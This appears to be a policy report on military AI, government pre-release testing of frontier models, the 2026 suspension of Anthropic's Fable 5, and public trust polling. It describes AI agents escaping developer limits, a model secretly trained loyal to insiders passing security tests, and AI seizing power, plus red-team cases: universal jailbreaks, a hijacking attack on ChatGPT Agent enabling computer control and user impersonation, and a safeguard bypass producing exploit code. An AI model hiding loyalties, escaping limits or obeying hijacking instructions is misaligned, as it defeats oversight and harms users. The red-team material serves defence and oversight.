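Supporters of military AI can reasonably argue that better models will save civilians. People get tired, forget old reports and can't look at every picture. A model could check each target against recent images and lists of schools and hospitals and flag conflicting records for the officer, which would have been well worth doing in Minab.

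Critics reply that militaries use the time they save to attack more targets. Suppose planners approve 100 strikes a day and two hit the wrong place. If AI halves that error rate but lets them approve 1,000 strikes a day, ten will hit the wrong place. With a fixed list of 1,000 targets, however, AI would cut the number of mistakes from 20 to ten. So the effect on civilians depends partly on whether faster planning leads to more strikes. Feldstein says the military is using these systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, which supports the critics.

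A military with enough reviewers can check a large number of targets carefully. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 250 people each working an eight-hour shift could give every target an hour of review by two people. Planners can also check many targets before a war begins. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the Iranian targets or how long they took.

Reviewers also need information that the model didn't use. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 5% of targets. If reviewers with recent pictures catch four out of five of those mistakes, they will miss mistakes on only 1% of the targets they review. If they look at the same outdated database the model used, they may catch almost none, however long they spend.

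The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing error rates for Maven and for human analysts on the same material, including camouflaged targets and bad weather. It could also test whether reviewers check the recommendations by planting known mistakes among them in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch. Records of how often officers reject a recommendation would help too, though a low rejection rate could result from either accurate software or careless review.

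The hardest thing to measure is whether AI reduces civilian deaths. Researchers would have to compare strikes planned with and without AI against similar targets, and count total deaths as well as deaths per strike. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, call for "transparent and auditable" methods. But the military says it can't tell whether it used AI in specific strikes, so it would first have to start recording when it uses AI.

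## Whether cooperation makes AI safer or concentrates power

Some of the people who most fear advanced AI want companies to work closely with governments. They hope that officials who test models and help guard them against theft will learn enough to regulate them well. Others fear that this cooperation will give a few officials and executives power that nobody else can check. Each side can point to events in 2026 that support its view.

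### How testing before release leads to fixes

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements, and neither can order a company to change anything. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work that goes roughly like this:

1. The company gives the testers a model or a prototype of its safeguards, sometimes before release.
2. The testers measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking and biology.
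3. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, works for a wide range of dangerous requests.
4. They report what worked, the company strengthens its safeguards, and the testers try again.

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf, and found two security flaws. The product's other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

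The British institute's work on biological misuse took longer. For about three months, its testers met OpenAI's staff roughly once a week. OpenAI let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and turned off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others identified settings that let harmful material through unchecked. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were much stronger. Testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they set off so many warnings in the process that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

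Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found weaknesses both before and after release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

The companies wrote these accounts and chose which successes to publish. Still, the details are specific, and few companies would invent a flaw that let strangers impersonate their users. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but seems to have found the two flaws after the product came out, so testing before release doesn't remove the need to test afterwards.

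None of these fixes required a company to sell anything to an army or a spy agency. Some tests need military secrets, as the nuclear classifier did, but a company can help with those tests without supplying a model for choosing targets. The safety argument therefore supports giving testers access to models, but it is a poor reason to accept every other kind of government work.

Government help in protecting models from theft is harder to assess because no results are public yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and models. This help could be valuable, since few companies could hold off a determined foreign intelligence service alone. But the research service warns that federal systems holding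 sensitive details about models give spies another target.

### If nobody can refuse an order

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A leader who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to hold buildings, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep the state running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

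AI that could do these people's jobs would remove that obstacle. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- The leaders of an AI company secretly train a model to be loyal to them. It passes its security tests, the armed forces adopt it, and it later helps those leaders take power.
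- A small group keeps for itself AI that is far better than people at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, and uses it to gain power until it can take over.

Secret work between AI companies and security agencies could make all of these easier, because it brings models into the armed forces while few people know what the models can do.

The proposed safeguards would partly make up for the loss of people who could refuse to help someone seize power. Companies would train models to refuse such help, have auditors check the models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. Governments would set rules for their own use of AI, oversee AI companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. The Pentagon already uses more than one supplier for its classified networks, though mainly to avoid depending on a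 single company.

The argument about coups concerns future systems, and no army has come close to replacing its soldiers with AI. People still approve the targets that Maven suggests, and they could refuse to carry out a coup. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely an AI-enabled coup is. But governments are signing contracts and setting rules for military AI now, and these may be hard to change once the armed forces depend on it.

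Another objection is that a model trained to refuse illegal orders will sometimes refuse legal ones, perhaps during a battle. Michael feared this after the Maduro raid. Armies function even though human soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, so a narrow rule against helping to overthrow a government seems workable. However, the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic may discourage companies from training such refusals into military models, because it treats a supplier's control over a model's behaviour as a possible security risk.

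Sharing powerful systems widely also conflicts with keeping them away from criminals. Giving ten organisations a model that finds serious software flaws helps protect against a single plotter, but it also gives thieves ten places to try to steal it from. Courts, legislators and independent auditors could get access under close supervision, which would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it.

Some people worry more that AI systems will seize power for themselves. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that human coups would make this more likely, because plotters who can't rely on many people to control their AI would have to trust it, giving a disloyal system an easy opportunity to take over.

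### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited companies to let the government examine new models early. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The test is classified. Companies may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and officials help choose those partners. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

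CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* criticises this as too timid. Kevin Hassett, who runs the White House National Economic Council, had earlier suggested approving AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected defenders. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

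The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable's safeguards. They had made it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The company thought the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

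Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports, as evidence for this view, that every model Anthropic tested, including small and older ones, could write the same code. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong". The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

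Governments will sometimes have good reason to stop a release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, the danger might be large enough to justify intervention in any other industry. But if Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing the model in June did almost nothing to hinder attackers, because they could do the same things with other models. The withdrawal led to one narrow fix, which Anthropic could have made while the model stayed available.

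Cooperation with testers had not protected Anthropic either. American officials and the British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was using the law to hurt Anthropic, a company it disliked. The feud over the Pentagon contract makes this plausible. But two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Revenge alone therefore can't explain the government's behaviour, though it may have made officials harsher with Anthropic.

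### Approval without published rules

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after the administration gave it the "green light" on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that the June order, the withdrawal of Fable, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework of August together amount to a licensing system. Companies may call their participation voluntary, but they have all seen what happened to Anthropic and may feel pressure to take part.

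The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June, as did the free-market James Madison Institute, which warns that a government able to hold back a company's revenue can "extract concessions". Conner works for a liberal think tank, but the worry extends beyond the president's usual opponents.

Conner gives hypothetical examples of how officials could abuse the system. Officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, hold up a company that competes with one in which the president's family has invested, or demand changes to a model's answers about politics. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but outsiders could not easily tell a legitimate decision from a corrupt one.

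In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the British institute could lose the early access that helped OpenAI improve its safeguards, and American officials would become the only government testers.

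Smaller AI companies have also complained about the secrecy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

An essay in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system that no statute authorizes. But the administration has not needed a formal one, because it has relied on an existing power over exports and on private requests that companies are afraid to refuse.

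### The NSA's place in the system

In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme (DiMolfetta). The agency's influence begins before a model is finished, because companies can ask it whether a model under development will count as covered. It also reportedly asked companies to pause cryptography research that used unreleased models.

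The Center for AI Safety cites reports that some officials wanted traditional security agencies, rather than CAISI, to lead on AI. There is a reasonable case for involving the NSA, which has more experience of foreign hackers than almost anyone. But the NSA also breaks into networks, so it has a stake in what it tests.

Under the June order, early access should come with confidentiality and "use" requirements. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether these requirements would let the NSA use a model in its own operations during the 30 days. If they do, an intelligence agency would briefly have a capability that almost nobody else had. That would be a mild version of the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors. It falls far short of a coup, partly because other agencies also take part and the company keeps its model.

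Government testing could also make a coup less likely. A company executive who planned to secretly make a model loyal to themselves would not want outsiders to examine it. The risk of a coup is therefore a reason for testing, as long as the testers also answer to someone outside the executive branch, such as Congress or the courts.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and "morally binding", but leaves room for later legislation.

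Independent audits are one of the safeguards against hidden loyalties, so this could be an improvement if auditors may examine unreleased models and tell anyone outside the company what they find. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that broke the terms would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not a fine.

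### Whether companies can criticise a government they depend on

Dependence on the government did not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from objecting publicly in June, though both did what it wanted. Anthropic warned that the standard used against Fable would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent process set out in law.

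It may have made Anthropic more accommodating. On 30 June the company promised the government earlier access to its models, computing power for testing and dedicated teams to work on shared priorities. It will also show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. These offers are useful, and some continue work Anthropic was already doing, but a company that has just got its best product back is in a weak position to refuse. Companies may also have withheld criticism, but there is no way to count how often.

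Bove thinks Anthropic had strong reasons to appease the administration, since it relies heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The contracts are probably the weaker reason, since most of Anthropic's customers are private businesses. An order shutting down its best model worldwide threatens the company far more than losing those contracts would. A company that refused all government work would face the same threat, so staying out of defence doesn't by itself make a company free to speak.

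### Whether a customer will regulate its suppliers strictly

Governments have had this conflict of interest before. The US Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it could not do all three properly, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate regulator.

Security agencies now want the best AI quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June memorandum tells officials to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff. An agency waiting for a model has a reason to overlook the model's faults, even without pressure to stay ahead of China.

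The withdrawal of Fable is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, because the government shut down one of the strongest models available even though its own agencies wanted Anthropic's technology. Yet the rules for the industry as a whole have stayed light. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Such interventions can be harsh on a company without holding the industry to a strict standard. If companies don't know which standard they must meet, they may conclude that good relations with officials matter more than safe models.

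### What a statute could do better

In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the June order created most of what a workable system needs but should have made it mandatory. The Congressional Research Service lists the gaps in a voluntary system: major developers may decline to join, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

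Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests secret while publishing a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether the rules apply to them. This would answer the best argument for secrecy, that a company or an attacker could prepare for published tests.

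| | Arrangements in 2026 | Statute along these lines |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies that agree to | Every developer above a public threshold |
| What the tests cover | Mainly hacking, under a classified standard | Whatever risks Congress names, with secret test details |
| How officials stop a release | Private requests or export controls | A temporary order that they must disclose |
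| Who can overrule them | No published procedure | Courts, and perhaps Congress |

A law could also require companies to report accidents. After several AI agents escaped the limits their developers had set, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate. Pillsbury notes that some states have already acted. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. Such a law can apply whether or not a company sells to the government. However, a draft federal bill would temporarily override some state AI laws.

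Laws also have drawbacks. Congress is slow, and a threshold that makes sense this year may cover the wrong models next year. A legal power to block models would pass to every future president, including one who wanted to abuse it, so the courts would have to be able to act within days. Even if a law forces a company to hand over a model, it can't easily produce the weekly meetings and quick repairs that made the British tests so useful.

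The two approaches can work together. A statute could require testing, reporting and a fair way to challenge decisions, and companies could continue to give testers more help than the law required. Until Congress passes one, companies can provide some of the missing openness themselves. If the framework allows it, they can give CAISI and the British institute the same access as the NSA. They can also tell the public whenever a government asks them to delay a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

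## How cooperation affects public trust in companies and governments

Most people can't read a classified contract or test a model's safeguards, so they have to decide whether to trust the company and the agency that can. That trust may be in competence, meaning that the models work and the staff use them well. It may be in motives, such as whether an agency wants to protect people or control them. Or it may be in accountability, meaning that a court, a legislature or some other outsider will catch abuses and stop them. Someone can think the NSA is skilled and well-meaning and still want a judge to approve its searches.

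Trust is also different from trustworthiness. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that aiming for more trust in general makes no sense, because people should trust only those who deserve it. Anthropic's popularity after it refused the Pentagon's terms illustrates the difference. Pearl (2026), in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, writes that the company became "a sort of folk hero" but that this reputation was probably somewhat unearned. The Washington Examiner commentary *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* is harsher, treating the stand as publicity. Anthropic lost business over its limits, which gave the public some evidence about its motives. But the public had almost no evidence about whether the limits worked, and Judge Lin later found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

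### Whom Americans backed in the Anthropic dispute

Three polls asked Americans to choose between AI companies and the military. The earliest, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), predates the Pentagon's deadline by two days. It asked whether AI companies should be allowed to restrict how people use their technology or should have to give the military full access. In March, YouGov (2026) asked whether companies should be able to restrict military use of their AI tools or the military should be able to use them any way it wants. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described the dispute and asked voters whether they sided with Anthropic or Hegseth.

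| Poll | People asked | For the company | For the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults | 53% (Democrats 58%, Republicans 43%) | 29% |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | US adults | 44% (Democrats 64%, Republicans 24%) | 25% (Democrats 10%, Republicans 47%) |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | 47% (Democrats 78%, Republicans 14%) | 31% (Democrats 4%, Republicans 62%) |

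The company came out ahead in every poll, but Republican support for it varied widely. In the ITIF poll, 65% of Republicans also agreed that companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. That statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no drawback. Support was lowest when the question named Hegseth, which probably led people to answer along party lines. But Trump also attacked Anthropic between the first poll and the other two, so the wording may explain only part of the difference.

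Many people had no firm view. Only 12% of those in the ITIF poll had heard a lot about the dispute, and 56% had heard little or nothing. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March, 41% said the government should negotiate limits or safeguards if a company refuses to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Another 16% would ban the company from doing business in the United States, 12% would require it to allow those uses, and 31% were unsure.

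People were more evenly divided over compulsion. In the ITIF poll, 45% opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply and 35% were in favour, though among Republicans 54% were in favour. Demand Progress (2026) reported a poll of 1,251 likely voters in which 53% thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations. That rose to 66%, and to 52% among Republicans, when the access was for analysing Americans' personal data. Demand Progress and ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) campaign for limits of this kind, but YouGov, which has no such stake in the result, also found more support for the companies' side.

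### Whether people see protective work differently

Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asking, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" Overall, 51% opposed this use of AI and 36% supported it. Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. Among people born between 1997 and 2008, 69% opposed it.

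Public views on AI surveillance depend heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac found an almost even split, 45% to 44%, on the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes", a phrase that doesn't specify who is being watched. When ARI asked whether the government should be allowed to use AI to continuously track and analyse Americans' communications and movements, 62% said no and 24% said yes.

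Democrats and Republicans agree much more about human control. In the ITIF poll, 79% of adults, including 81% of each party, said a person should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Much of this support seems to come from doubt about AI's competence, since 75% thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. The parties may have agreed because these questions did not ask people to choose between a company and the military.

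The public has no clear preference on defence work as a whole. EMI Research Solutions (2026) found that 31% supported AI companies working with the government on national security or defence technology, 32% opposed it and 37% were neutral. Republicans supported it by 47% to 19%, while Democrats opposed it by 39% to 25%. Overall support ranged from 22% to 42% depending on which company's panel of volunteers answered, so differences of a few points between online polls mean very little.

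No public poll seems to compare views on repairing software or detecting epidemics with views on weapons and surveillance. The closest evidence is a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), in which many Americans saw promise in AI for detecting threats and analysing intelligence. The AI professionals whom CSET surveyed in 2020 preferred disaster relief to combat. It is a reasonable but untested guess that the public would prefer protective work too.

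A company that works on biodefense, such as vaccines, to avoid controversy may still face it, because Americans' trust in their health agencies also divides by party. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) surveyed 1,063 adult citizens in February and found that 37% considered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) trustworthy and 31% untrustworthy, only slightly better than the Department of Defense at 35% and 33%. Democrats who trusted the CDC outnumbered those who distrusted it by 24 percentage points, while slightly more Republicans distrusted it than trusted it, by a margin of three points.

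### How long the backlash against OpenAI lasted

People's actions after OpenAI's deal are better evidence of strong feeling than their answers to pollsters. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app tracker Sensor Tower for the first few days. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295% higher than the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Daily US users fell by 13% that day and 5% the next. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

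American downloads of Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday. On 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time, and Claude became the most popular free iPhone app. But Claude had already climbed about 100 places in the rankings in the month before 22 February. ChatGPT still had a mobile audience about 60 times as large, and its daily users worldwide grew by 3% on 2 March.

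The spike in removals faded within weeks. Removals were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, but only 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower data cited by Futurism. Some of that increase came from ChatGPT having about 62% more monthly users than a year before. After a rough adjustment for this growth, removals per user were about three times the previous year's level in March and about 40% above it in April. The remaining increase could reflect lingering backlash or other causes, such as ChatGPT's introduction of advertisements.

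A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters in early March and 4 million by June. The campaign began in January, before the Pentagon deal, and nobody outside it has shown how many supporters cancelled a paid subscription. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) calculates that if 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, or 0.4% of its revenue target for the year.

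It is hard to blame OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon for the fall in ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market, which was down to 46.4% by the end of May, according to Pearl. By a different measure, its share of American mobile users had already dropped from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, and Google's Gemini had gained from the decline. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, described the trend three weeks before the deal. ChatGPT also still had more than a billion monthly users in June (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). The deal clearly caused a burst of anger and introduced many people to Claude, but it probably did OpenAI little lasting harm.

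Anthropic's investors were divided over its refusal. Fortune (2026) reported that many backed the company, which has a strong investor base in Europe, where people tend to be less sympathetic to the Pentagon. Others thought its rivals would take the work instead.

Employees objected too, but few left. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, saying that lethal autonomy and surveillance without judicial oversight had deserved more deliberation. About a dozen Google employees reportedly resigned over Project Maven in 2018, far fewer than signed the petition. Resignations are a poor measure of employees' trust, since leaving is much harder than signing a letter, and people who stay may hope to change the company from inside or be afraid to speak.

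### Trust in soldiers, spies and regulators

Americans trust their armed forces much more than the department that runs them. In June 2026, 61% told Gallup (2026) that they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, while in February 35% had called the Department of Defense trustworthy. The questions and answer scales differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people distinguish soldiers from the officials above them. A company that says it is helping the troops is appealing to the more trusted of the two, even though its contract is with the department.

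People trust the intelligence agencies less. In the same February survey, 29% called the NSA trustworthy and 29% untrustworthy, while 26% called the CIA trustworthy and 37% untrustworthy. ARI found that about 27% of adults trusted the federal government a great deal or a fair amount to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them, while 60% had little or no trust. The question doesn't separate trust in the government's motives from trust that it would be held accountable, so we can't tell from the answers whether people would feel differently if a court had to approve each search.

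People also doubt regulators. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a February survey of 5,119 adults. Of these, 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans that the government will regulate AI effectively, a change from earlier surveys, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

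This suggests that much of what looks like trust in institutions is trust in whoever runs them. AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump’s decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026) found that 92% of Democrats but only 20% of Republicans had little or no trust in Trump to make the right decisions about nuclear weapons. The split over Anthropic in March looks similar. Many people may have been judging the president rather than the contract. If so, some of them would change sides under a different president.

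There is also little sign that the dispute changed people's trust in AI itself. A second SCSP survey, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), surveyed 3,152 adults in June and found that trust was low and largely unchanged from 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell, but worry about jobs also rose, so it can't show that military work caused the decline.

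### What experiments have found

In an experiment published in 2016, Michael Horowitz gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information, which let him test cause in a way an ordinary poll cannot. Those who heard that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons were significantly more supportive of developing them. The 2025 Gallup survey found the same pattern. Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48% to 39%, but their views shifted towards support when the question supposed that another country was doing it first (Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025)).

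Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later tested three common objections to autonomous weapons: that they make mistakes, that nobody is responsible for the results, and that killing by machine is undignified. The first objection mattered most, as people's support depended significantly on how error-prone they believed the weapons were compared with human-operated ones. Accuracy figures for military AI could therefore change minds, even if the figures are misleading.

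Opposition to autonomous weapons can also persist after people hear detailed arguments. The University of Maryland gave people a briefing and arguments from both sides, which experts on each side had reviewed, before asking about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Afterwards, 74% supported the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. Support was similar among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%). Because everyone received the same material, the survey shows what informed people think but not which argument persuaded them.

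Openness affects trust less reliably. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues ran experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea in which some people received more information about government decisions. The effect on trust was weak and sometimes negative, especially in South Korea. This is not a good reason for secrecy, since people who learn about a bad decision ought to trust the government less. But officials who publish information only to become more popular may be disappointed and stop publishing it.

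No published experiment seems to test the disputed safeguards. A useful one would describe the same contract to all participants and vary three details: whether the company can see how the military uses its model, whether an outside inspector can check that use, and whether the public can read the terms. Varying the president's party as well could show how much of the reaction is to AI rather than to the party in power.

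### What the Snowden disclosures did to American companies

The clearest example of governments and companies losing public trust together began in June 2013, when newspapers started publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Some described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained customers' emails and files from Microsoft, Google, Apple, Facebook and others. The companies said they handed over data only when the law required it. That October, the Washington Post reported that the NSA had also tapped the private links between Google's data centres without the company's help. It hardly mattered to a customer in Germany or Brazil whether Google had cooperated, since the NSA could get the data either way.

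Foreign opinion of the US government fell quickly. In Germany, the share of people who told Pew that the government respected Americans' personal freedoms dropped from 81% in 2013 to 58% in 2014.

ITIF, the think tank behind the February poll, estimated in August 2013 that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in three years. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the total could reach $180 billion. People still quote these forecasts as if they were measured losses. ITIF based its estimate partly on an industry survey in which 10% of foreign respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American provider.

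American companies did not suffer a general collapse in sales after Snowden's disclosures, though sales might have grown even faster without the disclosures. Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled, from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group.

Some American companies did lose business. The German government ended a contract with the telecoms company Verizon in 2014, citing concerns about surveillance. In December 2013 Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a deal worth $4.5 billion, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA had ruined the Americans' chances. Brazil also gave price and access to the technology as reasons, so it is unclear how much of that loss was due to the spying.

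The disclosures had more lasting effects on law and engineering. Google and others encrypted the links between their data centres. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and the same year the European Union's highest court struck down Safe Harbor, an agreement that more than 4,000 companies had used to move personal data to the United States. Trust fell, but public exposure made companies and the government somewhat more trustworthy.

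### Europe's search for its own suppliers

Since 2025, European governments have had new reasons to worry about relying on US technology companies. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court, which later decided to move to German software. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities without France's permission.

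The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that AI models carry the same risk. A European ministry that relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would have lost access overnight, whatever the terms of its contract. This was a failure of accountability more than of competence or motives, because Europeans had no court or legislature where they could challenge the order.

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that trains Europe's best-known general-purpose AI models. The agreement gives the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. Mistral had begun working with Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones, in February 2025.

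A domestic supplier protects a government from foreign pressure, but with some loss of quality, since Mistral's models have generally been weaker than the best American ones. The supplier also still depends on American chips. Having a domestic supplier doesn't help a French citizen who worries more about the French government than the American one. That citizen, like an American, needs enforceable limits and an outsider who can check that they are followed.

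Other European governments have kept buying American technology. In 2025 the German armed forces' IT company chose to run some of its systems on Google's cloud, in its own data centres, and the British defence ministry expanded its work with Palantir. Trump's trade policy and doubts about American military protection are also major reasons Europe wants independence. Mistral's contract therefore shouldn't be treated as a measured effect of American AI companies working with the Pentagon.

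People in other countries are wary of the United States too, though less than of China. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These figures measure trust in regulation, not attitudes to spying. Foreigners also have a reason for distrust in OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on surveillance, which protect only Americans or people in the United States.

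### How trust passes from one side to the other

When companies and governments cooperate, public trust in one can extend to the other. When CAISI tests a model and finds its safeguards strong, people who trust CAISI have a reason to trust the model. When a respected company supplies an agency, people may assume that the agency's tools work and that someone decent has considered their purpose.

Cooperation can fail to build public trust in companies and governments, and can even reduce it. A government test reassures only people who think the testers are independent, and two thirds of Americans doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. Distrust of a customer can also spread to the supplier, as OpenAI found in March. It can spread between agencies too. NIST, a civilian agency, lost credibility among cryptographers over the NSA's role in Dual_EC_DRBG. A company that works with CISA or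 the CDC therefore has good reason to keep that work visibly separate from anything it does for an intelligence agency.

Refusing a government can win a company trust, but mostly from people who already distrust the government. Change Research found that 60% of independents sided with Anthropic and 17% with Hegseth, while Republicans sided heavily with Hegseth. A company that becomes a symbol for one party may find it harder to persuade the other party's supporters that its safety warnings are honest.

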